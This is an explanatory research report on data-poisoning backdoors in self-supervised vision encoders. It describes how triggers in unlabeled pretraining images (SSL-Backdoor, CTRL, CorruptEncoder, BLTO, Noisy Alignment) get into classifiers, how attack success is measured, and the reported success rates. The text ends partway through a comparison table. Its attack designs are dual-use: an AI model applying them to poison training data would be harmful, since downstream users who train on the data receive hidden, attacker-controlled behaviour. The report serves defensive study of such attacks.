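# Do backdoors planted in self-supervised pretraining data survive linear probing and fine-tuning?

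## What is a pretraining backdoor, and how could a downstream classifier inherit it?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an image classifier assign any image containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to a target class that an attacker chose in advance. The classifier still sorts ordinary images correctly. The trigger may be a small colored square pasted onto the picture or a perturbation too faint to see. In the classic attack, the attacker adds images with the trigger and false labels to the training set. To create a pretraining backdoor, the attacker intervenes earlier, when the training images have no labels.

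Labeling images is expensive, so instead of training a classifier from scratch, developers first train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its feature vector), on a large set of unlabeled images. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in vision encoders, describes this step, called self-supervised pretraining, as part of the dominant approach to building general-purpose models. A downstream user, often a different person or firm, then adds a small classifier, called the head, and trains it for their own task with far fewer labeled images. Hardly anyone looks through the unlabeled images. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SEER, an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images, and points out that checking such a collection by eye would cost about as much as labeling it.

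### Learning from unlabeled images

Most of the encoders in this literature learn from augmented views. The training program takes two random crops of an image, alters their colors or blurs them, and adjusts the encoder so that the two resulting views get similar feature vectors. Since a crop of a dog's ear and a crop of its muzzle must get similar vectors, the encoder learns to group images by content without any labels. An encoder could also meet this requirement by outputting the same vector for every image, and the main methods differ largely in how they prevent this.

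SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, uses the other images in the same training batch as negatives, meaning images whose vectors should end up far away. A batch of N images yields 2N views, and for two views i and j of one image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

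Here z is the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder, sim is cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way), and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as view i becomes more similar to its partner than to the other views in the batch. After pretraining, the developers discard the extra network and keep the encoder.

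MoCo v2 (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020, *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*) keeps its negatives in a queue and encodes them with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so it doesn't need huge batches. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) uses no negatives. One network learns to predict the output of a second, whose weights are a moving average of the first network's weights. SimSiam (Chen and He, 2020, *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*) uses neither negatives nor an averaged copy. It avoids collapsing to a constant output mainly by treating one view's vector as fixed while it updates the encoder through the other.

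To train a masked autoencoder, He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide about 75% of an image's patches and have the network fill in the missing pixels. The method needs little augmentation and still works tolerably with only a center crop, whereas view-based methods depend heavily on aggressive cropping and recoloring. It also never matches two views of an image, which matters for backdoors because the usual explanation of how a trigger gets into an encoder relies on that matching.

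### From a poisoned image to a misclassified one

SSL-Backdoor, by Saha and colleagues, was the first such attack on image-only pretraining. The attacker picks a target class, such as Rottweilers, pastes the trigger onto photographs of that class, and posts them on the web, where data-collection scripts can download them. The main experiment used ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, as the pretraining set. The researchers pasted the trigger at random positions on half the images of the target class, or about 650 pictures. This gave a poisoning rate (the share of pretraining images that carry the attacker's changes) of 0.5%.

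Someone unaware of the attack then pretrains an encoder on the collection by an ordinary method. A downstream user takes the encoder, gathers a labeled dataset and trains a classifier. On normal test images, the classifier performs as well as one built on a clean encoder. But when the attacker pastes the trigger onto a picture of something else, the classifier tends to label it "Rottweiler".

The downstream user's images and labels are all clean. Saha and colleagues kept the labeled images separate from the poisoned ones, so the trigger never appeared in the classifier's training data, and a user who inspected all of that data would find nothing wrong. Poisoning the labeled downstream set is a separate threat, which *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) studies both alone and combined with a poisoned encoder. It lets the attacker influence the classifier much more directly and is outside the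 question here.

A classifier trained with clean labels can inherit the backdoor only from the encoder. A head on a frozen encoder receives only feature vectors, not pixels. Suppose the encoder maps a triggered picture of a teapot to nearly the same vector as a picture of a Rottweiler. A head that has correctly learned to label that region of feature space "Rottweiler" will then label the teapot "Rottweiler" too. This closeness between triggered images and images of the target class is usually called entanglement.

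### Poisoned data and tampered encoders

An attacker can produce such an encoder in two ways, which this report calls data poisoning and encoder tampering. *FIDA* (2026), a paper on attacking face-recognition encoders, divides the field into data poisoning and model injection. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms data-level and encoder-level poisoning.

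In data poisoning, the attacker only adds or alters pretraining images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical threat model, in which the attacker does not know the architecture of the encoder or classifier, the training settings, or whether the user will train only the classifier or the full model. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) also assumes that the attacker does not know the architecture, the pretraining method or the optimizer.

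In encoder tampering, the attacker has access to the encoder's weights. The standard example is BadEncoder (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), in which the attacker retrains a clean encoder so that triggered images get feature vectors like those of the target class, while the vectors of clean images barely change. The attacker might be the organization that trained the encoder, or a third party who downloads a clean one, alters it and republishes it. Even with this access, the attacker cannot change the downstream data or training.

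Much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from tampered encoders and does not automatically apply to poisoned data. Someone who holds the weights can choose the training objective, measure how well the trigger works, and continue until it works well. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also fine-tunes several trial copies of the model and designs the trigger to work on them. A data poisoner releases some pictures and waits for someone to train on them. So even if a tampered backdoor survives retraining of the whole network, a poisoned one might not. It is more plausible that a poisoned backdoor would fail if a tampered one did, since tampering is the stronger attack, but this is still a guess because the two attacks may change different parts of the network.

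### What the downstream user trains

The finished classifier computes g(f(x)) for an image x, where f is the encoder and g is the head. Methods for training the classifier differ in which weights they change.

| Procedure | Encoder weights that change | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | None | One linear layer |
| Frozen-encoder evaluation with a deeper head | None | A few layers |
| Partial fine-tuning | Those of the last layers or blocks | Trained as well |
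| Full fine-tuning | All | Trained as well |

Linear probing is the usual test of an encoder's quality, and Saha and colleagues used it for the view-based methods. Other backdoor papers keep the encoder frozen but attach a larger head, such as the one Jia and colleagues used, which has two hidden layers with 512 and 256 units. The term "fine-tuning" is ambiguous in these papers. Li and colleagues write of a victim who "fine-tunes the downstream classifier", meaning the part on top of the encoder. The important distinction is whether downstream training changes the encoder's own weights. If the weights stay fixed, a triggered image has exactly the same feature vector after training as before, and the head can only change its decision boundaries around that vector. Updating the weights can shift the vector itself.

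He and colleagues measured accuracy on normal images while varying how many of their encoder's 24 blocks they tuned. Tuning none amounts to linear probing, and tuning all 24 is full fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.5% with no blocks tuned to 81.0% with one, and tuning four or six brought it close to the result of full fine-tuning, about 85%. Tuning only half of the last block, which the researchers describe as essentially the same as fine-tuning a deeper head, gave 79.1%. MoCo v3, a later relative of MoCo v2, beat the masked autoencoder under linear probing but lost to it once one or more blocks were tuned. For ordinary accuracy, a frozen encoder's score is therefore a poor guide to how the same encoder will perform once its weights can change. This is a reason to doubt that backdoor scores carry over from linear probing to fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

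Another choice is how many labeled images to use (the label budget). Saha and colleagues trained their linear heads on 1% or 10% of the labeled ImageNet-100 training set, far less than many users would have.

### Measuring the attack

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs the classifier to work on normal images. Clean accuracy measures this as the share of trigger-free test images that the classifier labels correctly. With MoCo v2 and 1% of the labels, Saha and colleagues found an average clean accuracy of 49.9% for clean encoders and 50.1% for poisoned ones, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

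The usual measure of the backdoor itself is the attack success rate, or ASR. The tester adds the trigger δ to all N test images and counts how many the classifier h assigns to the target class t:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : h(x_i + \delta) = t\}}{N}$$

An ASR means little unless it is compared with random guessing, which would score 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. Failed attacks score about the same. When Li and colleagues tested PoisonedEncoder, an older attack built to affect only specific images, its ASR was around 11% on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and a little over 1% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. An ASR of 11% on CIFAR-100 would have been a modest success, because it is well above chance.

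Even this baseline assumes that the classes are equally common and that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly over them. Jia and colleagues therefore measured the baseline directly, by adding the trigger to test images and running them through a classifier built on a clean encoder. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the classifier labeled 37.53% of these images as the target class with one clean encoder and 46.11% with another, even though SVHN has ten classes. The target, the digit one, was the most common class. The classifiers were also weak, with accuracies of 58.50% and 55.35% on clean images, and many of their errors probably fell into that class.

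Saha and colleagues instead report false positives, the number of test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. The ImageNet-100 test set has 50 images per class, so 4,950 are from outside the target class, and random guessing would produce about 50 false positives. For MoCo v2 with 1% of the labels, the average number of false positives on triggered images was 22.8 with a clean encoder and 461.1 with a poisoned one. Dividing by 4,950 gives rates of roughly 0.5% and 9.3%, which are easier to compare with an ASR from another paper.

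Plain ASR is most misleading with only two classes. Suppose a test set has 200 tissue images, half with a tumor and half without, and the target class is "no tumor". A clean classifier is right on 90% of each half, and the trigger has no effect on it. It still labels 90 of the healthy images and 10 of the tumor images "no tumor", so its ASR is 100 out of 200, or 50%. If 160 of the 200 images were healthy, the same classifier's ASR would be 74%.

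To remove this effect, Jin and colleagues also report a stricter flip rate. An image counts as a success only if it does not belong to the target class, the classifier did not already assign it to the target class without the trigger, and it does so with the trigger:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{flip}} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\; h(x_i) \neq t,\; h(x_i + \delta) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

where y is the true class. Both versions of the tissue example score zero. The denominator contains all non-target images, including those the classifier already got wrong in the attacker's favor, so a perfect attack on the 90%-accurate classifier would reach 90% and no more.

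The two measures can differ greatly. On Camelyon17, a two-class dataset of lymph-node tissue, Jin and colleagues fully fine-tuned an encoder carrying an older tampering attack called Latent Backdoor. The attack's plain ASR was 57.02%, but its flip rate was 1.89%.

The flip rate can also rise without a backdoor, because a trigger covers or distorts part of the image, and that alone can cause errors. Pasting the patch onto test images lowered the accuracy of Saha and colleagues' clean MoCo v2 models from 49.9% to 47.0%. With two classes, every new error on a non-target image is a flip to the target. Distinguishing a backdoor from this ordinary damage requires comparing the flip rate with that of a clean encoder on the same triggered images.

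## Why does a classifier trained only on clean labels respond to the trigger?

The classifier inherits the backdoor from the encoder, which places triggered images near the target class. Pretraining creates this association without using labels. The usual explanation is that the trigger and the target object appear together in the poisoned images, so pretraining pushes the encoder to represent them alike.

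### The trigger as part of a mixture

Li and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on their own attack, CTRL. The CTRL trigger is a faint change to certain frequencies in an image's color channels. It repeats across the whole picture, so almost any crop contains it. The attacker adds it only to images of the target class, say Rottweilers. Let x be one of these images, r the trigger, and x\* the image with the trigger added. The model assumes that the encoder f turns the combination into a weighted average:

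$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here f(r) is the feature vector of the trigger alone, and α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the result. The value of α is near 0 when the trigger barely affects the result and near 1 when almost nothing of the dog's features remains.

Pretraining pushes the encoder to give two augmented views of this image, x\* and x\*⁺, similar vectors. Multiplying out the similarity gives three terms:

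$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2\,S_{\text{dog}} + \alpha^2\,S_{\text{trigger}} + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{cross}}$$

S_dog is the similarity between the two views of the dog, S_trigger is the similarity between the two views of the trigger, and S_cross is the average similarity between the trigger in one view and the dog in the other. For vectors of length one, these are cosine similarities, so none can exceed 1. The first term grows when the two views of the dog get similar vectors, which pretraining aims for on any image. The second grows when the two views of the trigger do, which is easy because the trigger hardly changes. But if α is 0.5, these two terms together contribute at most 0.5. The other half has to come from the cross term, which grows as the vectors of the trigger and the dog move closer together. Because the same trigger is on hundreds of Rottweiler photographs,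 training repeatedly pulls these vectors together in roughly the same direction.

### Why a stronger trigger helps only up to a point

Li and colleagues use two assumptions to turn this into a lower bound on entanglement. The first, alignment, is that a well-trained encoder gives two views of the same image a similarity of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, and two views of the trigger a similarity of exactly 1. The second, uniformity, is that the encoder spreads images evenly over a sphere in feature space. The vectors of two unrelated images are then nearly perpendicular if the space has many dimensions, so their average similarity is about zero.

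By alignment, the three terms above add up to at least 1 − ε. The first two cannot exceed (1−α)² + α², so the cross term must supply the rest, which requires

$$f(x)^\top f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now suppose the attacker adds the trigger to an image x̃ from another class, such as a teapot. By uniformity, the teapot's own content has no similarity to a Rottweiler on average. The trigger contributes α times its similarity to the Rottweiler, so

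$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε = 0.05, the bound peaks at about 0.68 when α = 1 − √(ε/2) ≈ 0.84, and is about 0.26 at α = 0.3 and 0.14 at α = 0.97. A weak trigger barely moves the teapot's representation. A very strong one leaves almost nothing of the dog in the poisoned images, so the encoder can match two views of each image by the trigger alone, without linking the trigger to dogs.

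However, a falling lower bound only means a weaker guarantee. Measurements would be needed to show that the actual similarity falls.

### What the linear model leaves out

Another problem with the derivation is that it treats f(x), f(r) and f(x\*) as vectors of length one, but the average of two such vectors is shorter than one unless they point the same way. Requiring the mixture to have a similarity of nearly 1 with its other view therefore already forces the dog and trigger vectors close together. Actual pretraining losses use cosine similarity, which ignores length. If the dog, the trigger and α were identical in both views, the two mixtures would match perfectly however different the dog and the trigger were. The pull between the dog and the trigger must then come from differences between the views, such as the trigger taking up a larger share of one crop than of the other. The bound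 is therefore more useful as a statement of the intuition than as a proof about real encoders.

The weighted average is a simplification, because in a real network the effect of a trigger can depend on the image beneath it. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* includes residual terms for this in its decomposition. Some classes are also related to each other, although uniformity suggests they are not. When Saha and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on the full thousand-class ImageNet with Rottweiler as the target, the five classes that received the most misclassified images were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler and Doberman.

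Whether the trigger comes through augmentation unchanged matters a great deal in practice. Blurring, a common augmentation, damages CTRL's faint pattern. In *Noisy Alignment*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, leaving out the blur raised CTRL's ASR from 22.0% to 81.1% with SimCLR and from 13.4% to 67.9% with BYOL.

### From a shifted vector to a wrong label

A small example with made-up numbers shows how entanglement changes the output of a linear head. Suppose the head scores each class by how far a feature vector extends in that class's direction, and the class directions are perpendicular. A clean teapot scores 1 for "teapot" and 0 for "Rottweiler". Let ρ be the similarity between the trigger and the Rottweiler direction, and suppose the trigger has no teapot component.

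With the trigger added, the image scores 1 − α for "teapot" and αρ for "Rottweiler". It flips to the target class when

$$\alpha\rho > 1-\alpha$$

If α = 0.65 and ρ = 0.8, the scores are 0.52 for "Rottweiler" and 0.35 for "teapot", so the head outputs "Rottweiler". Rescaling the vector to length one would multiply both scores by the same factor, so the output would not change. If ρ were 0.5, the Rottweiler score would be 0.325 and the head would output "teapot". If α were 0.5 or less, the Rottweiler score could not exceed the teapot score, even if the trigger pointed exactly in the Rottweiler direction.

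The attack therefore works only if the trigger outweighs the rest of the image and points toward the target class. Training a head on a frozen encoder changes neither α nor ρ, but full fine-tuning can change both.

### Where triggered images end up

To see whether real encoders behave like this, Li and colleagues measured which clean images lie closest to the triggered ones. They took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten augmented versions of each. They then added the trigger to 1,000 other images, drawn from all classes, and found each one's 100 nearest neighbors among the augmented images. The entanglement ratio (ER) is the average share of these neighbors that belong to the target class t:

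$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[\#\{\text{neighbors of } f(x_*) \text{ in class } t\}\right], \qquad K = 100$$

As the researchers strengthened the trigger, both in the poisoned images and at test time, the ratio rose to 100% and then gradually fell to zero. The ASR also rose to 100% and fell to zero, but it started falling later. Li and colleagues suggest that the ASR fell later because a classifier divides all of feature space among the classes, so triggered images can move some distance from the target class's own images before they cross into another class's region.

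Both curves depend on trigger strength, so their similar shape alone does not prove that entanglement causes the misclassifications. A comparison with supervised training, in which the network learns from labeled images, strengthens the case. In that setting, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there as the trigger got stronger. Labels let the network connect the trigger to the target class directly, so triggered images don't need to resemble clean images of that class.

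Plots of the feature vectors fit this explanation. Li and colleagues made theirs with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbors together. They trained one network with labels on CIFAR-10 after adding the trigger to 1% of the training images. It reached an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 83%, but its triggered images formed a cluster well apart from the clean images of the target class. In a SimCLR encoder poisoned with CTRL, the two groups overlapped heavily. Saha and colleagues found much the same with MoCo v2 and a visible patch. The 50 triggered images they plotted lay close to the target class in the poisoned encoder but were scattered among all the classes in a clean one.

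Counting neighbors in the original feature space gives better evidence than a t-SNE plot, which can distort distances. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) counted the neighbors of clean images from the target class, treating poisoned images as an extra class. In networks trained with labels, poisoned images were about as rare among these neighbors as images of any other wrong class. With MoCo, the forerunner of MoCo v2, on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbors, roughly as many as clean images of the target class.

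The 2023 study also examined why overly strong triggers fail. The researchers estimated how much information about the original picture remained in a poisoned image's feature vector. In supervised training, this amount quickly fell to its minimum while the attack kept working. In self-supervised training, the attack worked best when some of the picture's content remained, and it failed when the trigger crowded that content out. This is the rise and fall that the mixing model predicts. The pattern is not peculiar to CTRL's trigger either, since the ASR of a visible square patch also rose and fell as the researchers enlarged it:

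| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

An attack success rate near zero is lower than random guessing would give. With the largest patches, the encoder was probably still responding strongly to the trigger, but placing the images outside the target class.

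Other measurements suggest that recognizing the trigger and linking it to the target class are partly separate. Li and colleagues found that a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 placed triggered images much closer to one another than the clean images of any class were. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) retested six poisoning attacks in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* and saw the same tight grouping, whatever the images originally showed. Yet several of these attacks often failed to get triggered images classified as the target class, and CTRL did no better than chance with MoCo v2. In terms of the example above, α can be high while ρ is low.

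The link also seems to form gradually across the network's layers. The 2023 study cut a poisoned SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a head on each shortened version. From the earliest cut to a later one to the last, the ASR rose from 15.2% to 54.2% to 86.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.1% to 83.1%. The backdoor grew stronger through the same layers that refined the ordinary features, which would make it hard to remove the backdoor without harming those features.

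### Does the trigger have to be in both views?

Saha and colleagues, whose attack predates CTRL, attribute the association to the trigger's rigidity and don't use a mixing model. Their trigger is a patch that looks almost the same wherever it appears, while dogs vary in pose, color and background. An encoder can therefore easily match two views of a poisoned photograph by learning to detect the patch. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them, much as it might learn to associate water with boats. At test time, the encoder responds so strongly to the patch that the rest of the picture hardly affects the result.

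Another possibility is that the attack relies on crops that cut the trigger out of one view. The encoder would then have to match a dog with a patch to a dog without one, and might come to treat the patch as a sign of the dog. To test this, Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 with one view from the poisoned image and the other from the clean original. The average number of false positives on triggered images fell from 461.1 to 52.0, compared with 22.8 for a clean encoder. In addition to this change, they put the trigger on random images from all classes, in both views, to help the encoder learn to recognize it. The average was then 46.8, so familiarity with the trigger was not enough to restore the attack.

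A likely reason is that the dog is still in both views. The encoder can match them by the dog and ignore the patch, just as it learns to ignore a change in color. In the mixing model, this would push α toward zero instead of bringing the trigger and the dog together.

Saha and colleagues also tested two older methods that do not match views. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the order of shuffled image tiles, and RotNet trains one to tell how far an image has been rotated. The attack barely affected either method. Jigsaw had 57.6 false positives, compared with 47.4 for a clean encoder, and RotNet had 62.8, compared with 48.8. This agrees with the view-matching explanation but supports it only weakly. Classifiers built on these encoders were only about 20% accurate on clean images, so there may have been no well-defined target class for the trigger to move toward.

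The explanations of Saha and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are compatible, since both require the trigger to appear with the target class and to persist across views. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) similarly describes a persistent trigger as becoming a "stable semantic cue". CTRL mainly adds a trigger that augmentation rarely removes. Augmentation removes a patch more easily. When Li and colleagues moved Saha's patch from random positions to a fixed corner, where crops often cut it off, its ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR fell from 33.2% to 10.5%, which is about chance.

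In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose CorruptEncoder, an attack that relies on separate crops instead. They argue that pasting a trigger onto a target-class photograph links the trigger to the class only weakly, because both views come from the same target-class image. CorruptEncoder's poisoned images are background scenes with the target object in a corner and the trigger in the remaining space. When one crop contains only the object and the other only the trigger, training directly pulls their vectors together. They chose the layout to make such pairs as likely as possible. Their calculation favored a background about twice the object's width or height, and the measured ASR peaked at this ratio.

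They tested the explanation by taking the second crop from a slightly enlarged area around the first, so that the two crops would usually contain the same things. The ASR fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. Removing random cropping lowered the ASR to 2%, but clean accuracy also dropped to 31.1%, so the low ASR could partly reflect a poor encoder. Keeping the cropping and turning off all the other augmentations lowered the ASR only to 69.3%.

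CorruptEncoder's result seems to conflict with Saha and colleagues' experiment, in which a trigger in only one view produced almost no backdoor. A difference between the two designs would explain both results, though no experiment has compared them directly on this point. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, the triggered view also showed the dog, which gave the encoder another way to match the pair. In CorruptEncoder's most useful pairs, the triggered view contains no target object and the background changes from one poisoned image to the next, so the trigger is the only feature that regularly accompanies the object.

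*Noisy Alignment* extends the crop-based method to handle triggered test images whose original content can outweigh the trigger. Its poisoned images place a target-class photograph next to a triggered photograph of something else, such as a panda. When the crops fall on different halves, training matches the panda and trigger to the target class, so the encoder learns to ignore the panda and associate the trigger with the target. In the linear example, this corresponds to raising α as well as ρ. Like CorruptEncoder, the attack depends on cropping. Requiring each crop to cover at least 80% of the image cut its ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%, though clean accuracy also fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

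## How often does the trigger work when the encoder is frozen?

Entanglement explains how a trigger can affect a classifier's output, but not how often it will. Published success rates on frozen encoders vary with the attack, the pretraining method and the target class. Groups testing the same attack on the same dataset have also reported very different results.

### Results from the original papers

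Saha and colleagues ran their main SSL-Backdoor experiment ten times on ImageNet-100, each time with a different target class and colored patch. The patches were 50 pixels wide. They poisoned 0.5% of the pretraining images and trained a linear head on 1% of the labels. The average false-positive rate on patched images was 9.3% with MoCo v2, 29.1% (1,442 of 4,950 non-target images) with BYOL, and 16.8% (830 images) with MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls each view toward similar images. Chance is about 1%, and the rates with clean encoders and the same patches were below 0.5%.

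Results varied widely by target class. With BYOL, the classifier labeled 74.4% of triggered non-target images "gas mask" when that was the target, but only 5.8% "vacuum cleaner", and a clean encoder already gave 2.5% for vacuum cleaners. With MSF, the rate was 50.9% for ambulances, but the attack had no effect for Rottweilers, with 14 images mislabeled in total against 15 with a clean encoder. The same patch and class gave 966 false positives with BYOL, so Rottweilers are not a hard target in general. Because each class had its own patch, the experiment can't show whether the class or the patch caused the variation between classes.

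The trigger also worked better when more images were poisoned. When Saha and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class (1% of the dataset), the average for MoCo v2 rose to 1,683 false positives, or 34.0%. With 0.05% of the dataset poisoned, the average was almost the same as for a clean encoder. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, with 0.1% of the images poisoned, the classifier labeled 1,013 triggered images "Rottweiler", about 2% of the non-target images. Li and colleagues later cited a success rate of 2% or less for SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, but that figure fits the full ImageNet result much better.

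Li and colleagues tested CTRL, the faint pattern that covers the whole image, by poisoning 1% of the pretraining images and training a two-layer head on 50 labeled images per class. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the ASR was 85.3% with SimCLR, 74.9% with SimSiam and 61.9% with BYOL. On ImageNet-100 it was between 20.4% and 39.2%, well above the 1.4% to 1.6% with clean encoders.

Several experimental choices favored CTRL. The researchers shrank the ImageNet-100 images to 64 × 64 pixels, left blurring out of the augmentations, and made the trigger twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%, but on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, this required a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. At equal strength, the ASR was 36%. Replacing the usual ResNet-18 encoder with ShuffleNet-V2, a more compact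 network, also lowered the ASR, from 85.3% to 38.3%.

Li and colleagues also trained the head on images from the test set, then tested it on the whole set. ImageNet-100 has exactly 50 test images per class, so on that dataset the head would have trained on every test image. This probably inflated clean accuracy more than the ASR, because the head never trained on triggered images.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed pattern with a learned one. Its attack, BLTO, uses a neural network to add a faint perturbation that differs from image to image. The attacker tunes this network on a simulated pretraining run so that triggered images stay close to the target class despite augmentation. With 1% of the images poisoned, the ASR was at least 84.6% in every combination of dataset and pretraining method, and it reached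 99.8% on ImageNet-100 with BYOL. The simulation used SimSiam, but the trigger also worked when the victim used SimCLR or BYOL. Adding blur to the victim's augmentations cut CTRL's ASR on ImageNet-100 from 35.6% to 1.0%, but BLTO's stayed at about 99%.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* returns to a visible patch, from the same set as SSL-Backdoor's. On ImageNet-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned and a linear head, the ASR was 64.8% with SimCLR, 71.4% with BYOL, 84.8% with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam. BadEncoder, which requires access to the encoder's weights, had an ASR between 94.2% and 98.4% in the same tests. Adding poisoned images therefore worked about as well as tampering with the encoder when the method was SimSiam, but much less well when it was SimCLR. The paper also gives a poisoning rate of 0.5% for CIFAR-10, but its count of about 2,500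 poisoned images would be 5% of that dataset's 50,000 training images.

All these attackers need to know which images show the target class. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) dropped this requirement in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* Their attacker uses a clean encoder to find a group of similar images and adds a simple fixed trigger to them, without choosing a target class in advance. With the better of their two selection methods, 90.4% of the images in a group came from one class on CIFAR-10, and 99.7% on ImageNet-100. The researchers measured the ASR toward whichever class received the most triggered images.

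On ImageNet-100, with 0.6% of the images poisoned and a linear head, this method's attack success rate was between 50.4% and 74.5%. With SimCLR, an attacker who knew the labels and poisoned the same class did only slightly better, at 75.0%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues poisoned 6% of the images and the attack succeeded 88.2% of the time without labels and 95.3% with them.

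Since this attack has no preset target, the best baseline is the same trigger on randomly selected images. Its success rate was between 6.1% and 14.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 0.9% and 6.5% on ImageNet-100. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the most commonly predicted class must account for at least 10% of all predictions. Because 6.1% is below that minimum, the researchers probably left out images that already belonged to the class.

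| Attack | Pretraining set | Poisoning rate | Head | Chance or baseline | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 0.5% | Linear | 1% | 9.3–29.1% (averages) |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 1% | Two layers | 10% | 61.9–85.3% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-100 | 1% | Two layers | 1% | 42.3–83.9% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 (64 × 64) | 1% | Two layers | 1% | 20.4–39.2% |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 1% | Downstream predictor | 10% | 84.6–94.8% |
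| BLTO | CIFAR-100 | 1% | Downstream predictor | 1% | 86.2–92.1% |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 1% | Downstream predictor | 1% | 96.5–99.8% |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 0.5% or 5% | Linear | 10% | 72.6–85.6% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 0.5% | Linear | 1% | 64.8–97.1% |
| No-label attack | CIFAR-10 | 6% | Linear | 6.1–14.9% | 41.4–88.2% |
| No-label attack | ImageNet-100 | 0.6% | Linear | 0.9–6.5% | 50.4–74.5% |

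The ranges cover the different pretraining methods in each paper.

### A trigger that works on clean encoders

BLTO's ASR should be compared with the ASR its trigger gets on clean encoders, not with random guessing. Noisy Alignment retested BLTO on CIFAR-10 and found an ASR of about 99% with poisoned encoders and 80% to 90% with encoders trained only on clean data. It attributes the high ASR on clean encoders to BLTO's perturbation, which itself carries strong features of the target class. If so, the trigger works largely by turning images into adversarial examples, which are altered so that ordinary models misclassify them. An attacker could get most of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 without poisoning the pretraining data.

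The developers therefore also report BLTO's ASR minus that of clean encoders. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 9.1 to 17.7 percentage points, but the high baseline limits how large it can be. With MoCo v2, the clean encoder's ASR was about 86%, so poisoning could add at most about 14 points, and it added 13.1. The evidence that poisoning contributes is clearer on ImageNet-100, where the raw ASR was 31.6% to 77.6%, and 23.1 to 47.1 points remained after subtracting the baseline.

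Sun and colleagues report an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 for encoders without a backdoor, which seems to contradict this. But their results table doesn't specify which trigger produced that figure, and the figure would be of little use for judging BLTO unless the test images carried BLTO's own perturbation. Any claim that BLTO's backdoor survives further training needs the same comparison with a clean encoder.

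### Six attacks under the same conditions

The original papers used different settings, so their results cannot be used to rank the attacks. Dai and colleagues tested six data-poisoning attacks in one framework, using a ResNet-18 encoder and four pretraining methods: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the images, chose "truck" as the target class and pretrained for 600 epochs (passes through the data). On ImageNet-100, they tested only the four attacks that had shown some effect on CIFAR-10.

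| Attack | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | ImageNet-100 (chance 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | About 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | Near chance |
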